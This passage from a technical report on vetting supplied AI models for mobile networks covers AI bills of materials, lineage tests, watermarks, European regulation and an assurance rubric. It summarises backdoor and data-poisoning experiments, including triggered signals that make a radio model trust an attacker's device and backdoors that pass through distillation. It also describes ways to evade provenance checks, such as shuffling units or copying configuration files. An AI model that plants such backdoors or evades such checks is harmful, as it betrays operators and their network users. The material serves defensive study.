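They also suggest signing only a sample of a very large dataset to save time. This would detect widespread corruption from a damaged disk but, like other checks on samples, would probably miss a few hundred altered records. A traffic file of 1.4 gigabytes is small enough to sign in full.

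Other projects create the record during training. According to Erfan and colleagues, AIBoMGen produces a signed AIBOM with hashes of the data and details of the software environment. AICert uses hardware to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. These methods leave less room for a supplier to omit something or invent a favorable account afterwards.

### False, secret and outdated declarations

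The most serious objection to AIBOMs is that a supplier can lie in one, and a supplier that had planted a backdoor would be very unlikely to declare it. CISA treats an SBOM's accuracy as a separate problem from its signature.

Friedman and Leiserson reply that contracts and laws against false claims can deter lying if the requirements are clear enough for a buyer to prove a breach. They are more doubtful about self-declarations that answer vague requirements. A buyer would struggle to prove that a supplier broke a promise of "responsibly sourced data", but could show that it had named the wrong parent model or hash. Their argument is strongest for careless suppliers and for honest ones whose problem began further up the chain. When a parent model turns out to be compromised, an operator with accurate AIBOMs can search them and find the affected products in minutes.

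Trade secrets are a harder problem with large language models. Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the biggest commercial developers keep their training data and lineage secret, so buyers know least about the origins of the most widely used models. They recommend recording each gap explicitly, hoping that visible gaps will gradually make disclosure more normal. That depends on customers being able to switch to another developer, and a small operator has little influence over a company with hundreds of millions of users.

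A supplier can often answer a specific question without revealing everything. It could confirm that a certain poisoned dataset was not in its training data, or let an independent assessor confirm it. Friedman and Leiserson suggest this approach for a European company that wants to know whether a model's data came from places with privacy protection. The rApp's buyer could likewise ask whether the traffic came from a network like its own. The supplier needs good internal records to answer, so it still has to do the work of making an AIBOM.

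Retraining a model also makes its AIBOM out of date. Under CISA's rule, the rApp, retrained monthly, would need 12 new AIBOMs a year. If the operator retrained a separate version for each of 30 regions every night, it would need about 900 a month. Safronov and colleagues argue that AIBOMs should keep up with a changing system without frequent regeneration, which appears to conflict with CISA's rule.

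CISA allows one SBOM to link to others, so an operator that retrains a model nightly could keep a fixed AIBOM for the parent model and the supplier's release, and add a short one for each night's version. The short AIBOM would contain the new weights hash, the dates of the added traffic data and a link to the fixed AIBOM. The training system can write it automatically.

Friedman and Leiserson note that modern AI systems fetch outside data and call tools while they run, so an AIBOM cannot capture their state at a given moment. For example, a language model that advises engineers may search a library of fault reports before it answers. If someone adds a false report to the library, the model's advice can change while its weights and AIBOM stay the same. To trace the bad advice, the operator would need a log of the documents the model retrieved for each answer.

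## Tests that infer a model's origin from its weights or answers

An operator usually has only the supplier's word that the parent model named in an AIBOM is correct. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face in which more than 60 per cent of models had no documented parent. Lineage tests, which are statistical tests of whether one model derives from another, can provide independent evidence. Some compare the two models' weights. Others compare only their answers, so they also work on a model that the supplier runs on its own servers.

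### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026 the network equipment company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that estimates whether two transformers share an origin. Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all language models. A user can compare two models or scan one against stored fingerprints of about 150 base models.

The first stage compares the models' configuration files, which describe features such as the number and width of layers. According to Cisco, if the two models have identical specifications, the kit classifies them as related without loading their weights. If the files are inconclusive, the second stage calculates five signals from the weights.

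| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Distances between selected rows of the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers |
| Embedding norm distribution | The sizes of that table's rows |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small layers that rescale the model's internal numbers and barely change in fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from first to last |
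| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The kit combines the signals into a weighted average between 0 and 1, skipping any it can't calculate. It also compares the models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, but leaves the result out of the score because unrelated models often share a tokenizer.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security reports that, with a threshold of 0.70, it classified 96.4 per cent of the pairs correctly. Its precision, the share of claimed matches that were real, was 98.1 per cent. Its recall, the share of real matches it found, was 94.6 per cent. These figures imply it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized models. Cisco attributes the four errors to extreme changes, such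 as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width.

The accuracy on new models is probably a little lower, because Cisco appears to have measured accuracy on the same benchmark of 111 pairs that it used to decide how much each signal should count (Cisco, *Model Provenance Kit* documentation).

The first stage can also be fooled, because under the documented rules a close match between configuration files produces the verdict "Confirmed Match" whatever the weights contain. A supplier could train an unrelated model with the same architecture as an approved parent and copy the parent's configuration file to get this verdict. Operators should therefore check the weight signals, which the kit shows separately when it compares two models. In scan mode, they also have to download Cisco's weight fingerprints first, because otherwise the kit uses only configuration files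 and tokenizers.

### Pruned and disguised copies

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a test that ignores configuration files once it has established that the two models have the same shape. It works on networks built from residual blocks, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Transformers have this structure. For each block, the test multiplies the matrix that produces the output by the matrix that receives the input, which gives a square matrix *M* of width *d*. It then calculates

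*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of *M*, and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training gives every residual network a strong diagonal pattern, so that pattern reveals nothing about ancestry. The remainder, *R*, is specific to one model's history. The test measures how closely the remainders of two models match and averages the result over all the blocks.

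The researchers tried this on language models of about 30 million parameters that they had trained themselves.

| Relation to the reference model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.999 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30 to 70 per cent | 0.937 |
| Distilled from the reference model | 0.002 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 |

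Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, usually by setting them to zero. Every pruned model scored at least 0.855, while no unrelated or distilled model scored above 0.004.

Someone hiding a copied model can also shuffle the units inside each block, which changes the file but not the model's answers. On public models, shuffling removed more than 93 per cent of the signal from a direct comparison of weights. Thakur and Khoury's score stayed the same, because the shuffle cancels out when the test multiplies the two matrices.

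Long retraining weakens the trace. The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.995 against the original, but CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on program code, scored 0.336. That was still far above the scores of seven independently trained models of the same shape, none of which exceeded 0.0004. A deliberate attack weakened the trace more. In one experiment on small networks, an attacker could lower the score to the threshold while losing only 1.5 per cent of the model's performance, but keeping it reliably below the threshold meant losing 12 per cent.

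Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score that any independent model achieves. If the *n* independent models are comparable to an unrelated model under test, that model scores higher than all of them with a probability of at most 1/(*n* + 1). Seven comparison models therefore allow a false-match rate of up to one in eight. To guarantee a rate of at most 5 per cent, an operator would need 19, and might have to train them itself if the architecture was rare.

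### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

A group called HonestAGI used a simpler weight comparison to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In the group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated how widely the weights vary in four types of matrix in each layer, plotted the results from the first layer to the last, and measured how well one model's curves matched another's. The Huawei and Alibaba models had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

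Huawei's research division denied copying an Alibaba model, saying it had developed and trained its model independently and had not based it on further training of another manufacturer's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Bin Adil and Aamir add that the repository containing the analysis disappeared, so no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

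The correlation is suggestive, but each curve has only one number per layer of the model. Different models in Alibaba's Qwen family had correlations from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training methods might explain part of a high correlation. An operator that found such a result for a supplier's model would have good reason to ask for the training records, but not enough evidence to accuse the supplier of lying.

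### Testing through queries alone

An operator can check a model it only rents by using a test that needs no access to the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same short, random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The test avoids prompts like "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue the same way. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, the test also measures, for comparison, the suspect's agreement with control models, which resemble the possible parent but are not the suspect's ancestors.

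Suppose an operator sends 1,000 prompts. Unrelated models agree with the suspect on 40 per cent of them, and the possible parent agrees on 52 per cent. The *z* value measures how many standard errors separate the two figures:

*z* = (0.52 − 0.40) / √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 7.7

A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. However, the formula treats 40 per cent as the exact rate for unrelated models, when the operator has estimated it from a sample of prompts. Nikolić and colleagues compare two measured rates, which allows for error in both. With 1,000 prompts for each, *z* falls to about 5.4, which is still very strong evidence.

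False matches are more likely if the operator has no particular parent in mind. Suppose it compares the suspect with 100 public models and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. With a baseline of exactly 40 per cent, agreement of about 42.5 per cent would pass. If none of the 100 is the parent, about five will still pass. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is more than 99 per cent.

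The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. Each candidate must then pass at the 0.05 per cent level, which here requires about 45 per cent agreement. The suspected parent, at 52 per cent, still passes easily. Nikolić and colleagues use a refinement called Holm-Bonferroni, which sorts the results from strongest to weakest and compares the first with 5 per cent divided by 100, the second with 5 per cent divided by 99, and so on. When the parent is unknown, they take the model that agrees most with the suspect and test whether it agrees more than every other candidate and control does. If the closest model is a control, the result is no match.

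This correction protects only against matches that occur by chance. Two companies that train on similar data can produce models that agree unusually often without sharing any weights, and sending more prompts makes such a resemblance look more significant. In the study, the test found more of the true parents when it used more than 1,000 prompts, but it also produced more false matches. With 3,000 prompts, it had a precision of 90 to 95 per cent and a recall of 80 to 90 per cent on more than 600 models.

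The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent on a set of general-purpose models and below 10 per cent on a more varied set. AdaptKey's model and OTel 2.0 have different parents, but AdaptKey and AT&T both trained on material about telecom standards, so an operator that used only general-purpose controls could mistake the shared vocabulary for shared ancestry.

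The test also assumes that the supplier is not trying to evade it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that the test does not show which model is the parent and which is the child, because agreement is the same in both directions. Release dates will often settle this.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that needs even less information, using only the distribution of a model's single-token answers. It assigned 59.5 per cent of 163 models to the correct family, compared with 18.4 per cent expected by chance. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports a token-based score that ranked a pair from the same lineage above a pair from different lineages 85.9 per cent of the time. These error rates are low enough for choosing which possible parent models to examine more closely, but too high for rejecting a supplier's model.

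### Merged models

Developers can combine several fine-tuned versions of one parent by averaging their weights, and the result has more than one immediate parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, tries to recover the recipe. It reads the same sample of positions in every model's weights, which takes 100 to 300 megabytes of downloads for a 15-gigabyte model. If *y* is the sample from the merged model and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the samples from its possible parents, then approximately

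*y* = α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

and the program finds the shares α that fit best. The condition that they add up to 1 is essential. The parents are nearly identical because they share an ancestor, so many different combinations would otherwise fit almost equally well. With the condition, the calculation depends on the small differences that fine-tuning made to each parent.

In one test, the developer of a merged model had published its parent models' shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the model "ambiguous" because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. Bin Adil and Aamir chose cautious thresholds to avoid false accusations.

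The user has to supply the list of possible parents. In another test, where the true parent was missing from the list, the program divided the shares among more distant ancestors, so they no longer showed how the model was made. In its ordinary lineage test, the program identified the right parent for all 13 models with a documented origin and reported no matches among 107 unrelated pairs, a good result on a small benchmark.

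For models that an operator can only query, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a procedure that looks for a set of ancestors instead of just one. Its benchmark contains 455 language models of up to three billion parameters, some of which are three steps removed from their oldest ancestor.

### Watermarks and false claims

Lineage tests rely on traces that training leaves by accident. A maker can also deliberately plant a trace, usually called a watermark or an embedded fingerprint, before releasing a model. The trace can be a pattern in the weights or a chosen response that the model gives to a secret input. The second kind is technically a backdoor, though its effect is harmless. A supplier that uses it should tell the operator, because a backdoor scanner might flag it.

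Modifying a model can remove its watermark. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey by Lukas and colleagues that examined watermarks for image classifiers and found none that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning. Yoon and colleagues describe a related problem with watermarks in generated text, where a model slightly favours words from a secret list. Fine-tuning the model or paraphrasing its text can erase this pattern. Someone else can also imitate the pattern to make text appear to come from a company that did not produce it.

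Model watermarks have a similar problem with false claims. A thief could fine-tune a stolen model to respond to a second secret input, and then both the maker and the thief could demonstrate a working watermark. The maker can guard against this by hashing its secret input and putting the hash in a public, dated log before releasing the model. The thief could also log a hash, but it would have a later date.

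### Two tests on a radio-fingerprinting model

*Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a watermark and a backdoor test to a radio model. It defines model forensics as investigating a model after an incident or dispute, and divides it into six areas, including tracing a model's maker, explaining poor performance and tracking a model's history through updates. The experiments cover two other areas, checking that a model is the authorised one and finding hidden malicious behaviour.

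The model does radio fingerprinting, which identifies individual transmitters by the effects of small hardware differences on their signals. A telecom network can use it to recognise devices before admitting them. Chen and colleagues used recordings of ten devices from the public WiSig dataset, with 5,000 samples per device. Each sample contained 1,024 measurements of the radio wave on two channels. They trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer network with residual blocks, on 70 per cent of the samples, tested it on 20 per cent and used the rest for validation.

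To embed the watermark, the researchers mixed signals from several of the devices in fixed proportions and trained the model to label the mixture as an eleventh identity. An investigator can later check a suspect model by feeding it the mixture and seeing whether it gives that label. The researchers also repeated the check after fine-tuning the watermarked model on different devices, as an operator might when adding new equipment.

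The backdoor attack poisoned between 15 and 50 per cent of the training signals. It shifted their phase and changed their strength during a fixed time window, then relabelled them all as one target device.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary signals | Response to the secret signal |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 98.82% | Watermark recognised 99.95% of the time, with no false positives |
| Watermarked, then fine-tuned | 94.25% | Watermark recognised 100% of the time, with 0.02% false positives |
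| Backdoored, 15% of data poisoned | 98.40% | Attack succeeded 94.20% of the time |
| Backdoored, 50% of data poisoned | 96.91% | Attack succeeded 97.98% of the time |

If a backdoor makes a model accept an attacker's transmitter as a trusted device, the model's accuracy on ordinary signals would give little hint of the problem. To test a way of detecting such a backdoor, Chen and colleagues poisoned 30 per cent of the data and recorded the activity of the model's last hidden layer for clean and triggered signals. They plotted each record as a point on a map using t-SNE, which places similar records close together. Clean and triggered signals formed separate groups, and a simple classifier trained on the map told them apart with 98.97 per cent accuracy.

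The detector learned from examples of triggered signals, but an operator investigating a real model would not know the trigger. The 98.97 per cent therefore shows that the backdoor leaves a clear mark inside the model, but does not measure how often an operator would find a backdoor. The attacker also needed a large share of the training data, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to poison a language model.

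The watermark result is more directly useful, although the researchers tested ordinary fine-tuning but not deliberate removal. Because the watermark survived fine-tuning, it cannot show that a model is unchanged. Chen and colleagues also built a model with both a watermark and a backdoor, and the watermark still worked. A correct response is therefore evidence of who made the model, but an operator still needs a hash to check the file's integrity.

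An operator using this method would also have to make sure it never admits the eleventh identity. Otherwise, anyone who learned the secret mixture could transmit it to gain access.

Chen and colleagues describe another study, in which Mahajan and Burleson put three kinds of watermark into a classifier for LoRa, a long-range radio technology for sensors. One is a signature in the weights that reveals later pruning, quantization or fine-tuning, which a watermark that survives such changes does not reveal. The classifier kept an accuracy of 94.6 per cent, and the watermark check succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time.

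### Small models in radio control

Most lineage tests are built for language models, but many models that forecast traffic or choose antenna settings are small and produce no text. The hypothetical load-forecasting rApp is a transformer with 12 million parameters, while Cisco's stored fingerprints cover models that process language and have at least 135 million. The operator could still use Cisco's kit to compare the rApp directly with its declared parent, but two of the kit's five signals describe a table of tokens, which a numerical forecasting model may not have. Cisco's accuracy figures do not apply to a comparison based on the other three signals.

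Thakur and Khoury's test looks more promising here. They also tried it on networks only 48 units wide, trained to predict numbers, which are closer to a traffic forecaster. Related models stayed distinguishable even after the researchers pruned 85 per cent of their weights. The lowest score among them was 0.58, and the highest for any unrelated model was 0.20. But the test does not work on plain feedforward or recurrent networks, which engineers have long used for forecasting and control.

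Query tests need more adaptation because two competent forecasters will give similar answers when both are nearly right, and two xApps that choose between four antenna settings will often pick the same one because it is the best. Comparing the models' mistakes would be more informative. Nikolić and colleagues also tried choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed. This cut the agreement between their most similar pair of pretrained models from 64 to 16 per cent, and the test then needed about 500 prompts instead of 3,000. An operator could similarly test forecasters on unusual days, when independent models would be expected to make different mistakes.

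Eavesdropping on a network can reveal a small model's architecture, but not its parent model. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment called FLARE, which used the size and timing of encrypted wireless traffic during federated learning to identify, with few errors, which of two common types of neural network a participant was training.

A small model may also have no parent, because training one from scratch takes little compute. A lineage test that finds no match is then correct, but the operator still knows nothing about the training data.

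### Distilled models

Distillation is the hardest case for weight tests because the new model, called the student, can start from random weights and copy none from the teacher it imitates. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distillation made the student agree with its teacher more often, but the student's lineage score was no higher than an unrelated model's. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that examines weights can detect distillation.

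Researchers also disagree about whether a distilled model descends from its teacher. Cisco's "Model Provenance Constitution" counts distillation as descent, along with fine-tuning, merging and quantization, but excludes a shared architecture, tokenizer or training dataset. Thakur and Khoury classify a student with fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher. Two experts could therefore get the same score for the same model and report opposite conclusions to the operator. A contract that asks for a model's parents should state whether that includes teachers.

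Training on text written by another model is another borderline case. Cisco's definition does not count it as descent, so Phi-4, which generated training text for OTel 2.0, would not be a parent of that model. The definition also treats doubtful pairs as independent, because a false accusation can do immediate harm. An operator searching its network for relatives of a compromised model is instead concerned about missing one, because that could leave a backdoor in service. The operator should treat "independent" in a doubtful case as unresolved.

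A behavioural test may detect influence that the weights do not show. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and others on its own weights. It also used Qwen models to produce synthetic training data, according to its documentation. The researchers found each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours in two catalogues and counted how many were Qwen models. One catalogue used the weight signals from Cisco's kit, and the other used behavioural fingerprints from a company called VAIL.

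| Documented source of the Nemotron weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. The middle group, NVIDIA's own models, is no closer to Qwen than chance would predict when judged by weights, but somewhat closer when judged by behaviour. Chang and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have influenced these models through training data or as a teacher, although differences between the two catalogues could also explain the gap. The group includes Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the parent of AdaptKey's telecom model, but the results are group averages and do not show that Qwen influenced Nemotron-3-Nano-30B in particular.

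A model's teacher matters for security as well as licensing. Chang and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who built backdoors that passed from a teacher to its student through distillation. An operator could therefore receive a backdoor from a company whose weights it never installed, and a weight test would not trace the backdoor to that company.

However, the supplier normally has a record that the tests cannot recover. To distil a forecaster, it would have collected the teacher's answers and trained on them. It can list those answers in the AIBOM like any other dataset, with the file's hash, the teacher's name and version, and the collection dates.

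## How an operator can decide whether to accept a supplied model

An operator seldom has complete evidence when deciding whether to install a model. It can confirm that the files are intact and who signed them, but it usually has to take the supplier's word for the training data, and a lineage test may not establish which parent model the supplied one came from. How much doubt the operator can accept depends on what the model would control and how quickly engineers could undo a mistake. Laws and telecom rules also limit which models it can accept.

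### What European standards and law require

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, deals most directly with supplied models. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The standard is not a law, and Estonia's catalogue of standards (EVS, 2025) links it to no directive or regulation. It therefore binds an operator only through a contract, a regulator's decision or the operator's own policy.

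An operator that follows the ETSI standard must assess the security risks of any outside component and carry out due diligence on its provider. It must also repeat the evaluations of a released model instead of relying on the supplier's scores. AdaptKey's combined score of 596, for example, was measured with up to five attempts per question, so an operator would have to rerun the tests, preferably with one attempt per question. An operator may still choose a poorly documented model, but it must explain the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. ETSI's example of an acceptable reason is that no other supplier offers the component.

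The ETSI standard requires developers to release hashes of their model components and keep an audit trail of the models and datasets they use, but it only recommends that they show this documentation to operators. Developers must also record where public training data came from, but are only advised to list the sources of other data. The invented load-forecasting rApp was trained on traffic data licensed from another operator, so its supplier could meet the standard without telling the buyer anything about that data.

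The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and the whole Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline. The reporting duties also cover products already on the market, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). A manufacturer that learns of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting must notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to SC Media UK's *EU Cyber Resilience Act to impose new software security obligations*.

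The duty to produce an SBOM starts only in December 2027, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Even then, the SBOM needs to cover only a product's top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer does not have to give it to customers, so an operator that wants one should require it by contract. The reporting duty has a similar gap, since a supplier that found poisoned records in its training data, but no sign that anyone had exploited them, might conclude that it had nothing to report.

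The EU's AI Act was amended in 2026 by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The Act classes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, which could include AI in a mobile network. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for such systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to a system already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Suppliers that retrain a model every month will need to know whether retraining counts as a substantial modification.

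The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only improves performance, optimises a service or makes automation more convenient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The load-forecasting rApp saves energy, so it probably falls outside the high-risk rules. This is less clear if it could switch off the only signal in a remote valley and prevent an emergency call. The Commission's guidelines on classifying systems were still in draft when the amendment appeared, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

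If the rApp is not high-risk, the AI Act's rules on the quality and governance of training data do not apply to it. So for many network models, neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act requires the supplier to tell a buyer what data it used to train the model.

### Rules on high-risk suppliers

European governments have argued for years about equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and the outcome may also affect AI models. In 2020 the EU issued the 5G Security Toolbox, a set of voluntary measures for restricting risky suppliers. *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* (Kara, 2026) describes binding measures in Sweden, an authorisation regime in France and uneven uptake elsewhere. Euronews (2026) reports that frustration with this unevenness led the European Commission to propose binding rules in January 2026, as part of a revision of the Cybersecurity Act.

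Under the proposal, the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and then list suppliers that the country controls. Operators would have 36 months to remove listed suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for the most serious violations at 7 per cent of global annual turnover.

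Member states have since weakened the plan. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that in May they doubted whether the EU has the power to act in this area. By September they wanted a more flexible deadline that took account of the risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. The chief executives of 17 European operators then warned that replacing equipment could use up the money for 5G and 6G, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). That newspaper is Chinese state media and has an interest in the result, but the operators raised the concern about cost themselves.

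Kitson (2026) reported on 3 December, in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, that member states would no longer designate countries and would assess individual companies instead. The revision is not yet law, so it could change again.

National governments can already exclude suppliers. In 2022 the Estonian operator Elisa Eesti applied to use Huawei hardware and software in its networks, and the authorities judged the equipment a risk to national security. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. The *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), written by a legal adviser to the court, concludes that governments may exclude equipment because of its manufacturer, but only if they specifically assess its intended use and risks. A "general suspicion" is not enough. The opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule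 later.

The United States has gone further. Its telecom regulator, the FCC, keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Since 2022 the FCC has barred imports and sales of new telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which are both on the list. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Covered List Ban* (2026) reports that the FCC banned more Chinese networking gear in June 2026. Foreign-made advanced robots followed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. These additions cover hardware, not model weights that anyone can download.

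It is unclear whether the European rules would apply to a model's parent. Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2* says that the January proposal covered components from listed suppliers and products containing them. If the final law keeps that wording and treats weights as a component, an operator could break the law by installing an rApp from a Danish company that had fine-tuned a listed supplier's model. The operator would need the parent's name in the AIBOM to discover the link to the listed supplier.

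### Models from Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so an operator that excludes them loses some capability. The loss is small for a load forecaster, which a supplier can train from scratch at little cost. It may be larger for a language model that reads fault reports and proposes repairs, but the operator should test this on its own tasks.

Supporters of exclusion worry about what a government could make a company do. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) describes the "non-technical" risks covered by the Commission's proposal, which include a foreign state influencing a supplier to disrupt a service or hide vulnerabilities in a product. A model's producer is in the best position to hide a backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a skilled producer can sometimes make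 one undetectable. Mobile networks are also a more obvious target for a hostile state than most businesses. If no test can rule out such a backdoor, the only sure protection is to refuse the producer's models.

Researchers at F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, raised further concerns about Chinese open-weight models, Help Net Security reports. Developers mostly do not disclose their training data, nobody outside can guarantee the integrity of the training process, and a developer may have fine-tuned a model for reasons that are hard to see. But these concerns also apply to many American and European models. Google has not published the training data for Gemma, and F5 itself lists Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral as having security limitations of their own. An operator in Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably ask what the United States government might require of an American developer.

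A downloaded model gives its maker less power than a base station gives its manufacturer. Equipment makers often have maintenance access and send regular updates, but an operator can run downloaded weights on its own servers, block outgoing connections and never install a new version. If the model had a backdoor, its maker would still need to get the trigger into the model's input.

A ban based on a model's country of origin would also miss much of the tampering that researchers and criminals have carried out. ProjectDiscovery, a security company unconnected with Alibaba, put its backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen, and criminals published the fake Qwen2 repositories. Either could have used an American model. An operator that bans Chinese models also has to decide whether the ban covers the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on Qwen weights and those it trained partly on text written by Qwen.

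The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU wants rules that are proportionate, evidence-based and technology-neutral, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The chamber represents companies that the rules would hurt, but the Advocate General's demand for a specific assessment is fairly close to its position.

The disagreement is largely about what could count as evidence. Nobody can prove from the weights that a determined producer left no backdoor, so an operator that requires proof of safety could never accept a model, whichever country it comes from. An operator can instead treat a government's influence over the producer as one risk among several and consider it alongside the harm the model could do. On that basis, it could let a Qwen-based assistant summarise fault reports on an isolated server but not reconfigure cells. The case for exclusion is strongest where a model acts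 on the network directly, and where national security agencies know something they cannot publish.

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, mainly in their cloud services, according to Cao's *China's 3 big telecoms operators rush to integrate DeepSeek models*. China Telecom has also trained its own TeleChat3 models on domestic chips. US sanctions had cut it off from advanced American semiconductor technology, according to RCR Wireless News' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*.

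### An assurance profile for RIC applications

Where the law leaves the decision to the operator, the operator needs a consistent way to weigh a supplier's evidence. Chiu (2026), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications*, proposes a rubric for xApps and rApps. The rubric supplements the O-RAN security requirements with evidence about how the supplier made and released the application. The evidence falls into three families, each with four levels.

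| Level | Development practices | SBOM and known vulnerabilities | Build and release records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ad hoc review only | No SBOM required | Unsigned or unverifiable files |
| 1 | Written development policy, basic review | SBOM in SPDX or CycloneDX, basic scan | Signed files, version labels that nobody can reassign |
| 2 | Protected build and release systems | SBOM, list of approved components, monitoring | Controlled build with a verifiable record, roughly SLSA Level 2 |
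| 3 | Different people for different duties, hardened build machines | SBOM, plus a statement of which known vulnerabilities affect the product or a documented process for exceptions | Hardened build platform, protection against reinstalling old releases, optional public log |

The weakest family sets the application's level. If *D*, *S* and *P* are the levels for development, SBOM and build records, the overall level is

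*L* = min(*D*, *S*, *P*)

The operator chooses the level it requires for each part of its network and admits only applications that reach it.

Chiu also outlines a program that would check submissions. It would confirm that a trusted party signed the files, compare the dependencies with an approved list, and match the builder and code repository in the build record with the expected ones. It would also check that the application requests no more permissions than the operator has approved. The program would then return Accept, Escalate (a person has to review the submission) or Block. A submission with an untrusted signature fails outright, but the program can escalate one with an unexpected dependency or excessive permission.

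The weakest-family rule makes sense because an attacker needs only one way in. Careful signing adds little protection if anyone at the supplier can change the code just before it is signed. The malicious TanStack packages would probably have passed the check on builder and repository, because their build records were correct and the weakness was in the build process. But a single overall level hides why a supplier scored low. A supplier with three engineers may be unable to divide duties between them and so never reach Level 3, however good its records are. An operator should therefore keep all three grades alongside the overall level.

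Chiu evaluated the profile only by working through three hypothetical attacks. In one, an attacker publishes a tampered update to an xApp under a genuine version label. In another, a build fetches a malicious package that has the same name as one of the supplier's internal packages. In the last, an insider at the operator tries to give an xApp excessive permissions. In this analysis, the profile blocks or escalates all three. Chiu did not measure how often the program would accept a bad application or reject a good one, or how long the checks would take. Chiu also did not test whether two reviewers would give the same grades, which is a concern because terms like "basic review" and "hardened" are loose. Before relying on the profile, an operator could ask two engineers to grade the same five applications separately and compare the results.

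### The load-forecasting rApp under the profile

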